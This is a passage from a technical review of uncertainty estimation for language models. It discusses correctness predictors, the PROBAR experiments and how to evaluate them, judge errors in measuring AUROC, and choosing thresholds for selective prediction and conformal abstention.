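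Skipping sampling can save a lot of time. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) timed several uncertainty measures on GSM8K with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds per question, while their own measure, which uses only the question, took 0.3 seconds. Most of the 151.8 seconds presumably went to generating samples, which PROBAR also needs. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the compromise of estimating uncertainty from the first few tokens of a single response.

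Some published predictors estimate how often sampled answers are correct, which is close to the adequacy probability. Others predict whether one particular answer is correct, or how much the answers will vary.

### Predicting the share of correct samples

The earliest close relative is P(IK), the probability that "I know", from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It is the probability that a model answers a question correctly when sampled at temperature 1. (Their better-known P(True) judges one given answer.) They trained the predictor in three steps:

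1. Sample 30 answers to each training question and mark each one right or wrong using reference answers.
2. Turn every answer into a training example. If 20 of the 30 are right, the training set gets 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
3. Add a head to the model, meaning a small extra output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability. Train the head and the rest of the model together to minimise the cross-entropy loss.

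If a share $s$ of the copies say "I know" and the head predicts $q$, the average loss on that question is

$$-s \ln q - (1-s) \ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = s$. The copies therefore have the same effect as a single label of 20/30.

On new trivia questions, the predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model closely matched the observed shares of correct answers. They separated questions the model gets right more than half the time from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. The predictions also changed with context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

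These models are now four years old, so the method matters more than the figures, but one finding is still a useful warning. Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models, A and B, and looked at the questions that only one model got right. The average prediction from A's predictor was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. This small difference suggests that the predictor had mostly learned how hard a question is for models in general.

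*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicts the same kind of share with a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it reads the prompt. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It also leaves the model unchanged, whereas P(IK) requires retraining the whole model, which creates a separate copy.

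Each training label came from 50 responses for small Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers. On competition maths problems, the rank correlation between the shares predicted from activations and the observed shares was 0.64 for two Qwen models. For GPT-OSS it was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.40 at high effort. A predictor using only the question's words reached 0.47 for Qwen and between 0.25 and 0.42 for GPT-OSS. The activations add information, but the ranking is still rough. Probes on the same activations predicted how hard the problems were for human students much better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, so a probe that predicts difficulty well may be predicting difficulty for humans rather than for the model.

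A high share of correct answers doesn't always mean the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model can get right about 75% of the time by naming numbers at random. A P(IK) of about 0.75 would be misleading here as a measure of what the model knows, but correct as the probability of an adequate response.

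### Predicting whether one answer is correct

An assessor is a model that learns from past evaluation results to predict whether another model will succeed. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built one for tasks such as putting dates into a standard format. Its inputs were simple features of the prompt, such as whether the text contains digits, and facts about the language model, such as its size. It predicted whether the answer at temperature 0 would exactly match the reference.

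For GPT-3 models, the assessor's AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the probability GPT-3 gave its own answer, which is available only after generation. The assessor probably did well partly because the test prompts varied. They contained between zero and ten worked examples, and GPT-3 did much better with more of them, so many of the comparisons were easy.

Zhou and colleagues also tried rejecting every prompt that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed about a fifth of the prompts and 46% of the failures. But GPT-3 had answered 226 of the 5,340 rejected prompts (4.2%) correctly, so the assessor's lowest predictions were too low.

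Probes can predict the same target. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged a model's activations over the questions it got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. With $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ and $\mu$ the midpoint of the two averages, a new question with activations $h$ scores

$$\frac{(h-\mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

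The score is positive if the question lies on the "right" side of the midpoint. It isn't a probability, although it could be converted into one. About 160 training questions were enough for robust performance, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540.

Chen and colleagues' method needs no training. After the question, they ask the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately, then measure the probability of "Yes" without generating any text. Their measure, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of this probability over the model's layers and the last few tokens, with the most weight on the last layer and token. Its average AUROC for predicting whether the greedy response is correct was between 0.60 and 0.67 for three models. In the timed comparison, it reached 0.668 and semantic entropy reached 0.600, but the probability of the generated answer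 reached 0.685 and took 25.1 seconds. They say that methods that use a generated answer still generally perform better, and they do not cover open or subjective questions.

All three methods predict whether one greedy response will be correct. If a calibrated predictor of this kind gives 0.8, about 80% of prompts with that score should have a correct greedy response. We can't infer from the score how often a sampled response to any one of those prompts would be correct. For a product that delivers greedy responses, though, greedy correctness is the better target, because the probability that a sampled response is adequate doesn't describe the greedy response.

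### Predicting entropy

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy and finds that they work even on activations from before the first generated token. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Phillips, Wu and colleagues predict the whole distribution of meanings. They sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts and use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. A small student network then learns to use the language model's activations on the prompt to predict where those vectors will fall. Its prediction is a mixture of bell curves, and the spread of the mixture is the uncertainty score.

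Phillips and colleagues compared these methods on seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer generated at temperature 0.1 is correct:

| Score | Samples needed for a new prompt | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |
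| Self-distillation | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The probe trained on correctness beat both predictors of entropy on both sets. Phillips and colleagues recommend self-distillation partly for cases where correctness labels are unavailable or expensive. That advantage matters less to anyone who has already built an adequacy classifier, because the classifier can supply similar labels.

Predicting entropy also brings back the problem with open-ended prompts. In one of the paper's illustrations, an underspecified prompt gets a higher score than a precise one, which is correct if the aim is to predict spread.

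### Noise in the training labels

P(IK) and the success-rate probe are therefore the methods to copy, but both were trained on answers graded against reference answers. To predict the probability of an adequate response, one would train on the adequacy classifier's labels instead. None of the studies above did this, so the accuracy they report is only a rough guide to how well such a predictor would work.

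The labels would be noisy. If a prompt's true value is 0.8, a label based on ten responses has a standard deviation of 0.13. This noise doesn't bias the predictor. With a squared-error loss, the expected loss of a prediction $q$ on a label from $N$ responses is

$$(q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N},$$

and the second term doesn't depend on $q$, so $q = p$ is still the best prediction. The noise only means that the predictor needs more data.

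If prompts are plentiful, it is better to spread a fixed number of responses over many prompts than to draw many responses to each of a few. Suppose the predictor can't tell apart a group of prompts whose adequacy probabilities average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best it can do is learn that average. Ten responses to each of ten prompts give an estimate of the average with a standard error of 0.075, while one response to each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.046.

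Noisy labels make a predictor look worse in testing than it is, especially if the true probabilities lie close together. If those probabilities were spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.40 with labels estimated from five responses each, and 0.81 with labels from 50.

This may explain part of the decline that Lugoloobi and colleagues found as GPT-OSS reasoned more. Each label came from only five responses, and GPT-OSS succeeds more often at high effort, so its success probabilities probably lie closer together near 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that success becomes harder to read from the activations, but the correlation for question length, which doesn't depend on activations, also fell, from 0.30 to 0.19.

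### Bias from the adequacy classifier

A predictor trained on the classifier's verdicts learns the probability that the classifier accepts a response, so more training data doesn't remove the classifier's bias. The correction for sampled scores also works on predictions, under the same assumptions and with the same loss of precision.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the predictor learns the pattern. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* often rejected answers that were different but valid. A predictor trained on such verdicts could learn to score all open-ended prompts too low. A test that used the same judge's verdicts would count those low scores as accurate, so the test set needs some human labels.

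### Prompts unlike the training set

A predictor learns whatever distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones in its training data, and that distinction may not hold elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training P(IK) first on TriviaQA alone and then on four kinds of task. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

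| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

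On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to almost everything and did worse than if it had always predicted 0.5. The direction of the error is also unpredictable. On GSM8K, the predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar boundary. Their probes, trained on trivia, worked on questions about cities, birth years and simple sums, but were close to chance on GSM8K however much trivia was in the training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes, trained on maths, did predict success at maths, so activations carry that information, but not along the direction the trivia probe learned. Assessors that used a general-purpose embedding of the question did slightly better than the probe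 on new trivia but clearly worse on the other factual sets, so performance on familiar questions is a poor guide to which predictor will transfer.

### Auditing with a few samples

Phillips and colleagues advise checking on held-out data that a student tracks the sampled answers before using it. This catches a badly trained student, but if the held-out prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, it doesn't show how well the student does on other kinds of prompts. Checking that requires sampling responses to live prompts.

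Suppose the classifier judges two responses to each of 200 randomly chosen live prompts. The predictions average 0.85, but the classifier accepts only 292 of the 400 responses, or 73%. The margin of error on that share is about 5 points, so the predictor is too optimistic for this traffic. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the average, so the comparison is worth repeating for each main type of prompt and for prompts with high predictions, with more samples where a group is small.

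Two responses per prompt are also enough to check the ranking without the distortion from noisy labels. Let $\hat{q}$ be the prediction, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 or 0 according to the verdicts on the two responses. If the draws are independent, the covariance of $s_1$ and $s_2$ across prompts equals the variance of the true acceptance probability, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{q}, p) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat{q}, s_1)}{\mathrm{sd}(\hat{q})\sqrt{\mathrm{cov}(s_1, s_2)}},$$

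where $p$ is the probability that the classifier accepts a response. With 200 prompts this is only a rough estimate, but it would reveal a predictor that had stopped working. A person should label some of the same responses, because the audit otherwise shares the classifier's bias.

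## Testing whether the score predicts correct answers

PROBAR is useful for selective prediction only if the model's answers are right more often on prompts with high scores. A test of this has four steps:

1. Sample responses to each test prompt and compute the score.
2. Generate the answer a user would receive, and have a correctness judge compare it with reference answers.
3. Compute the AUROC.
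4. Sort the prompts by score and compute the share of correct answers among the top prompt, the top two, and so on. Plotted against coverage, these shares form a precision-coverage curve.

Scores should be compared on the same prompts, answers and verdicts. Their precision-coverage curves then all end at the same point, because precision at full coverage is the model's accuracy. A better score has a higher curve before that point.

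Small test sets give imprecise estimates of AUROC. If the true AUROC is 0.8 and half the answers are right, Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.12 with 50 prompts, 0.08 with 123 and 0.03 with 1,070. The estimated difference in AUROC between two scores is usually more precise, because the same mix of easy and hard prompts affects both estimates. To measure its uncertainty, one can redraw the prompts with replacement a thousand times, compute the difference each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

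### The PROBAR experiments

Ilia and Aziz tested OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, using ten sampled responses per prompt. The three datasets called for different procedures:

| | Abg-COQA | AmbigQA | Provo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about a passage | Answer a question from memory | Supply the next word of a text |
| Test prompts | 123 ambiguous, 123 unambiguous | 1,070 ambiguous | 100 original texts, 100 corrupted |
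| Answer tested | Greedy response | Greedy response | One of the sampled words |
| Correctness judge | GPT-3.5 with reference answers | GPT-3.5 with reference answers | Exact match with a word people gave |
| Adequacy classifier | Mistral 12B | Mistral 22B | Mistral 12B |

The Provo Corpus contains the beginnings of English texts, each with about 40 next words suggested by different people. OPT models are good at predicting the next word because they were trained to do it. To get more failures, Ilia and Aziz made the corrupted prompts by replacing each text with a random one of the same length.

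The test compares PROBAR with three other scores, including normalised entropy and normalised semantic entropy, the confidence scores described earlier. Dividing each entropy by its maximum can weaken these baselines. For example, the normalised score is 0 whether ten responses split evenly between two meanings or have ten different meanings. Without normalisation, the semantic entropies are 0.69 and 2.30 nats respectively. A fair test would therefore report both versions.

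The third score, P(Adequate), is adapted from P(True), a method by Kadavath and colleagues. P(True) shows a model a question, several of its own sampled answers and one proposed answer, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to (A). P(Adequate) changes the options to (A) "plausible" and (B) "not plausible", and divides the probability of (A) by the combined probability of (A) and (B). If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.03 and (B) 0.01, with the rest spread over other text, the score is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75.

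### Results on the three datasets

Ilia and Aziz plot the AUROC values without listing them, so the order of the scores is clearer than the size of the differences. They have released their generations and labels, so others could recompute the values.

On the Abg-COQA test prompts, PROBAR was the best score on the ambiguous questions, the unambiguous ones and both combined, though in one case the two entropies did about as well. The paper suggests this can happen when a model is confident in a single response that is also right. On the development set, which has 130 questions of each kind, PROBAR matched or beat the other scores for every model except OPT-13B. PROBAR also had better precision-coverage curves in almost every setting.

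On AmbigQA, PROBAR did best for three of the models, and OPT-13B was again the exception. Ilia and Aziz point to the finding, mentioned earlier, that the models' answers to these questions varied mostly in wording. This makes it less surprising that entropy did well, but the finding applies to the OPT models generally, so it doesn't explain why only OPT-13B was an exception.

PROBAR also did best on Provo for all four models, but two features of that test favour it. The first is the use of corrupted texts. A random text is still ordinary English, so a model's predictions for its next word should vary about as much as usual, and entropy can't show that the text is the wrong one. The annotators judged the words against the original text. The adequacy classifier presumably did too, which would give PROBAR information that entropy lacked.

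Second, the tested word was one of the words PROBAR counted, which inflates the AUROC. Suppose every prompt had an adequacy probability of exactly 0.5, so that no score could predict which answers were right. If the classifier's verdicts were all correct, PROBAR would still reach an AUROC of 0.68, because each right answer raises its own prompt's score. Computing the score from the other nine responses would bring the AUROC back to 0.5. The inflation on Provo is probably smaller, since the classifier makes many errors. The same overlap affects another check on Abg-COQA, in which Ilia and Aziz tested sampled responses instead of greedy ones and found a similar pattern.

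### The test with human labels

Semantic entropy might have done badly only because the entailment model grouped the responses incorrectly. To rule this out, Ilia and Aziz used the 50 Abg-COQA questions whose responses they had labelled for adequacy. They also judged by hand which responses had the same meaning and whether each greedy response was correct.

PROBAR with hand-labelled responses beat semantic entropy with hand-made groups by a large margin for all four models. PROBAR with the automatic classifier also beat it. Better grouping would therefore not have made semantic entropy match PROBAR on these questions.

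The test is small, though. The greedy responses were right for 60% to 74% of the 50 questions, depending on the model, which leaves only 13 to 20 wrong answers per model. Ilia and Aziz had also chosen the classifier by its F1 on the same questions, so its AUROC there is somewhat optimistic. (This doesn't affect the main Abg-COQA results, which come from other questions.) The same people labelled the sampled and greedy responses, so an annotator who misread a passage could mislabel both in the same way and make PROBAR look better.

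### The missing baseline

Suppose that, instead of judging ten sampled responses, the annotators in this test had looked only at the greedy response. They would have predicted its correctness perfectly, because their verdict on it was the definition of correctness. With a perfect judge, it is always better to judge the delivered answer directly. Sampling can improve the prediction only if the judge makes mistakes. (It is still useful for other purposes, such as estimating how often a product that samples its answers will succeed.)

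An automatic judge does make mistakes, so sampling might help. But the published comparison can't show whether it did, because PROBAR and P(Adequate) differ in two ways at once:

| Judge | Verdict on the greedy response | Share of sampled responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The OPT model itself | P(Adequate) | Not tested |
| A Mistral model | Not tested | PROBAR |

Unlike the Mistral judges, the OPT models were not trained to follow instructions, so they are likely to be poor judges. PROBAR's lead over P(Adequate) could therefore come entirely from its better judge. Comparisons with the entropies have the same problem, because the entropies don't use a judge of adequacy. The experiments lack the baseline needed to test this explanation, which is a single verdict from the Mistral judge on the greedy response.

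We can estimate how well this baseline would do. A yes-or-no verdict with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + r - f}{2}.$$

The rates that Ilia and Aziz published for the 12B judge on sampled responses give the baseline 0.76 to 0.77 for the four OPT models. The rates on greedy responses may differ, but PROBAR probably has to exceed about 0.77 for its ten samples to be useful for this purpose. The baseline could do better if it used the judge's probability of answering "True" instead of the verdict alone, because the probability distinguishes doubtful cases from clear ones.

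Whether sampling helps depends on how closely the greedy response's correctness follows the adequacy probability. Take a judge with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.28, whose errors are independent. A single verdict then has an AUROC of 0.76. The table shows roughly what PROBAR would achieve with ten samples:

| Adequacy probability when the greedy response is right | Adequacy probability when it is wrong | PROBAR's AUROC |
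|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 |

In the first row, averaging ten verdicts cancels out most of the judge's mistakes, and the samples predict very well whether the greedy response is correct. In the last row, the samples predict this so poorly that judging the greedy response directly works better. Sampling helps less if the judge repeats its mistakes across responses to the same prompt, as real judges often do.

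The closest published evidence concerns P(True). *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) compared 14 scores on question-answering datasets. P(True) ranked among the best three in 25% of the comparisons. Semantic entropy did so in 12.5%, or in 56% with probabilities adjusted for response length. So neither approach is clearly better when the model judges itself, and semantic entropy's ranking depends heavily on whether this adjustment is made. These results don't show how well a stronger judge would do with a single response.

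### Errors in the correctness judge

The AUROC also depends on how answers are judged correct. A traditional method is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. In the usual version, a long answer scores lower because most of its words have no match. If the reference is "red", the answer "The book was red" scores 0.40, while "The book that her mother found was red" scores 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, only the first counts as correct.

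Ilia and Aziz compared ROUGE-L and two language models with their hand labels for the 50 greedy responses from each OPT model. The reported rates imply the following totals over all four OPT models:

| Correctness judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 99 of 137 | 10 of 63 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Mistral 22B | 109 of 137 | 14 of 63 | 0.79–0.86 |
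| GPT-3.5 | 123 of 137 | 14 of 63 | 0.87–0.93 |

ROUGE-L is worse than its F1 suggests. A judge that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 0.75 to 0.85 and would beat ROUGE-L for three of the four models. GPT-3.5 has a higher F1 than such a judge for every model, but it still misjudged 28 of the 200 answers (14%).

Such errors shrink the measured differences between scores. Ielanskyi and colleagues consider a judge that reverses each verdict at random with probability $e$. A true AUROC of $A$ then appears as

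$$A(1-2e) + e.$$

With $e = 0.1$, an AUROC of 0.9 appears as 0.82 and one of 0.7 as 0.66, while one of 0.5 doesn't change. The better the score, the more it loses. This formula is exact when half of the answers are right. For other cases, let $\alpha$ be the share of accepted answers that are right and $\beta$ the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Take one accepted and one rejected answer at random. With probability $\alpha\beta$, the judge has both correct, and the accepted answer has the higher score with probability $A$. With probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, the judge has them the wrong way round, and the probability is $1-A$. Otherwise both answers are right or both are wrong, and the probability is 1/2. Adding these up gives

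$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\alpha + \beta - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

provided that the judge's errors don't depend on the score.

For GPT-3.5, $\alpha$ is 0.90 and $\beta$ is 0.78, so true AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.7 would appear as 0.77 and 0.64. With ROUGE-L they would appear as 0.70 and 0.60, halving the difference between them. Ilia and Aziz saw a similar effect when they replaced the hand labels with labels from GPT-3.5, and the AUROCs of the more informative scores fell most. In this respect, their main results may understate PROBAR's lead.

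### Errors that the score and the judge share

If the correctness judge's errors depend on the score, they can change the ranking of the scores as well as the size of the differences. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found this effect with response length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, which tested eight uncertainty scores with seven correctness judges on four datasets and four models. One score, the probability of the whole response, is a product of token probabilities, so it tends to be lower for longer responses. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers. When it judges correctness, long answers tend to get low confidence and be marked wrong, which makes the score seem to predict errors. Response length alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores when ROUGE-L or a similar method judged correctness, but it ranked last when language models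 did.

Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language models as correctness judges. They also had four people label each of 450 responses, and language models' judgments matched these labels best. But they warn that if the same language model also helps compute the score, its errors will probably affect both the score and the correctness judgments, which could inflate the AUROC.

PROBAR is exposed to this problem because it always needs its own judge, the adequacy classifier. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 greedy answers are right, 10 repeat a popular misconception that both the adequacy classifier and the correctness judge accept, and 20 are obviously wrong. PROBAR gives 0.9 to the first 80 prompts and 0.2 to the rest. Its true AUROC is 0.83, because it gives the misconceptions the same score as the right answers. But the correctness judge counts the misconceptions as right, so the measured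 AUROC is 1. Semantic entropy's measured AUROC isn't inflated in this way unless the answers it favours happen to be the ones the judge gets wrong.

Ilia and Aziz reduced this risk by using judges from different companies, with Mistral models as adequacy classifiers and GPT-3.5 as the correctness judge, but the judges' instructions overlap. On AmbigQA, the adequacy classifier judges whether an answer is plausible given its training data. The correctness judge is given reference answers, but it is also instructed to accept an answer that doesn't match them if its training data supports the answer. A misconception that both models learned could therefore pass both checks. This is less likely on Abg-COQA, where both judges are given the passage.

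Hand labels can reveal whether the automatic judge and the score share errors. Judge errors that are independent of the score pull AUROC towards 0.5, so a useful score should have a lower AUROC with the judge's verdicts than with human ones. If its AUROC is higher, shared errors are the likely cause. On the 50 hand-labelled Abg-COQA questions, PROBAR did worse with GPT-3.5's verdicts, which suggests that shared errors weren't the main influence there. There is no such check for AmbigQA, where shared errors seem most likely.

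Using several correctness judges also helps. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute the AUROC separately with each of several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a score's AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and going beyond ten added little. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, but it makes it harder to choose a judge that favours a particular score. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the judge that most favoured each score, the share of comparisons in which semantic entropy ranked among the best three rose from 12.5% to 33%, and the share for answer length rose from 31% to 56%. Answer length is worth including as a baseline because it ranked in the top three so often even with the averaged judges, although it did poorly in the study by Santilli and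 colleagues.

### Tests that need no correctness judge

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, generate problems such as matrix multiplication, each with exactly one correct output. Any part of the output, such as one entry of the matrix, is correct only if it matches the known answer exactly. They can generate unlimited new problems, so a model can't have memorised the answers. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on this benchmark, called SALT.

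SALT removes errors in the correctness labels, but it can test only part of the case for PROBAR. Each problem has one right answer, so any variation in meaning is a sign of error, as semantic entropy assumes. SALT could show whether PROBAR catches mistakes that a model repeats, provided the adequacy classifier can solve the problems, but not whether PROBAR is better than semantic entropy on open-ended prompts.

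Constrained writing is a more suitable test. A prompt might ask for a sentence of exactly twelve words that ends with "river". Many sentences with different meanings satisfy it, and a program can check each one. Ielanskyi and colleagues used a dataset of this kind, COLLIE, as well as programming problems with unit tests. Automatic correctness judges that compared responses with a reference did badly on COLLIE, because a good response can differ completely in meaning from the reference. Only the largest judge models, given a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the uncertainty scores in an order at all similar to the one from the exact checks. Judges could fail in the same way on any open-ended prompt for which the reference list is incomplete.

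Amit and colleagues also distinguish between computing AUROC by comparing parts of long responses across all responses and comparing only parts of the same response. The first AUROC can be high merely because the score is higher for easy problems, even if the score can't identify the errors within any one response. Mixing different kinds of prompts causes a similar problem. If a model answers 80% of unambiguous questions and 40% of ambiguous ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both, a score that only distinguishes ambiguous from unambiguous questions would have an AUROC of 0.71 on the mixture but 0.5 on each kind alone. Ilia and Aziz's separate results for the two kinds are therefore more informative than their combined result.

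### Whether the results hold for newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of PROBAR on current instruction-tuned models, though someone may have tested the same score under another name. This matters because OPT models have only been pretrained, meaning trained to continue text. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that all the uncertainty scores they tested, including semantic entropy and P(True), did poorly on pretrained models, and they recommend evaluating such models separately. PROBAR may therefore have beaten unusually weak baselines.

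Instruction-tuned models may also vary less or in different ways. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, compared models' next words on Provo with the words people gave, using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Two groups of people differed by 0.44 on average. GPT-2, an older pretrained model, differed from people by 0.61, and Mistral-7B-Instruct by 0.81. Training Mistral on several human answers per text reduced its distance to 0.50 and made its words more diverse, which suggests that its original predictions were too narrow.

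If a newer model gives fewer of the possible good answers, PROBAR's advantage on open-ended prompts will shrink. But a model that varies less may also repeat its mistakes more consistently, which favours PROBAR if its judge is good enough. These effects work in opposite directions, so we can't infer from the OPT results whether PROBAR would lead on a current model, or by how much.

Recent work on newer models covers other scores. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured how much a model's final answer changes over repeated runs. On 520 combinations of prompt and model, this simple measure did about as well as semantic entropy. Both measure variation, so the result doesn't show what an outside judge would add. Amit and colleagues, who mainly tested scores based on token probabilities, found that reasoning made models more accurate but their confidence less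 predictive of which parts were correct. The score discussed here therefore needs to be tested separately on reasoning models.

### A checklist for a fair test

1. **Models.** Use the model and sampling settings that users will get. Report results for pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models separately.
2. **Prompts.** Include open-ended prompts and prompts with a single right meaning, and report each kind separately. Don't create failures by corrupting the prompt in a way that only the adequacy classifier can detect.
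3. **Baselines.** Have the adequacy classifier judge the delivered answer once, and use its probability as the score if it is available. Also include semantic entropy with and without normalisation, P(True) and the length of the answer.
4. **Cost.** Compare methods that cost about the same. The budget for ten samples and ten verdicts could instead pay for several different judges to assess the delivered answer.
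5. **Samples.** Never count the delivered answer among the responses used to compute its own score.
6. **Choices made in advance.** Choose the classifier, its prompt and the number of samples on one set of prompts, and test on another.
7. **Correctness.** Check answers with a program where possible. Otherwise use several correctness judges from different families than the adequacy classifier, and average the AUROCs.
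8. **Human labels.** Have people who haven't seen any scores label some of the delivered answers. Include answers that both automatic judges accept, since these are where shared errors hide. Compare the AUROC with human and automatic verdicts on the same answers.
9. **Results.** Publish the AUROC values as numbers, along with the model's accuracy, the precision at the coverage the product needs, and a 95% interval for the difference between PROBAR and the best baseline.

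## Acting on the score

The simplest way to act on a score is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when the score is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and silence is worth 0. If the answer is right with probability $\pi$, delivering it earns $\pi - c(1-\pi)$ points on average. That is better than silence when

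$$\pi > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the break-even probability is 0.75. A score of 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean a 75% chance that the delivered answer is right, but held-out prompts with known correct answers show how the two are related. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with these results:

| Score | Prompts | Delivered answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.0 | 400 | 93% |
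| 0.7 or 0.8 | 250 | 78% |
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 200 | 55% |
| 0.4 or less | 150 | 22% |

Three thresholds then have the following effects. The last three columns give the total points for different costs of a wrong answer.

| Threshold | Coverage | Precision | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 93% | 344 | 288 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 87% | 484 | 318 | −180 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 80% | 504 | 158 | −880 |

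Each of the three thresholds is the best for one of the penalties. To choose a threshold, compare the break-even point with the precision of answers scoring just above the threshold, not the precision of all delivered answers. At a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 75%. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds answers that are right only 55% of the time and loses 160 points, even though the precision of all delivered answers is still 80%.

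Silence may also carry a penalty, for example if the user then has to phone a helpline. If the penalty is $s$ points, the break-even probability falls to $(c-s)/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$ and $s = 1$, it is 0.5, and the lowest threshold in the table becomes the best.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used an equivalent rule with payoffs of $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes $\tau$ the break-even probability. They tested it with Qwen3-14B at $\tau = 0.65$ and $\tau = 0.85$. One system used the model's own P(True), converted to a probability with 500 labelled answers. Another used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict correctness. On TriviaQA, the system with the trained copy answered more questions than the P(True) system (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller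 share of its answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). A better score can improve both coverage and precision, while moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

When both systems were tested on another set of questions, NQ-Open, without refitting the probabilities, the trained selector still did better than P(True) but scored lower than a system that never answers. A threshold needs to be chosen again for each new kind of prompt.

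### Turning a threshold into a guarantee

The error rates in the example come from one set of 1,000 prompts, and another set would give slightly different rates. Conformal methods set the threshold with a small margin for this variation, which gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply such a method to withholding answers. Let $E(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong answers that a system with threshold $\lambda$ would deliver on $n$ calibration prompts. They choose the lowest threshold for which

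$$\frac{E(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha.$$

The extra 1 counts the next prompt as an error in advance. In the example, the system delivers 28, 83 and 173 wrong answers at thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. For $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.7 is the lowest of the three that qualifies, since (83 + 1)/1,001 is about 0.084. The probability that the system delivers a wrong answer to a new prompt is then at most 10%.

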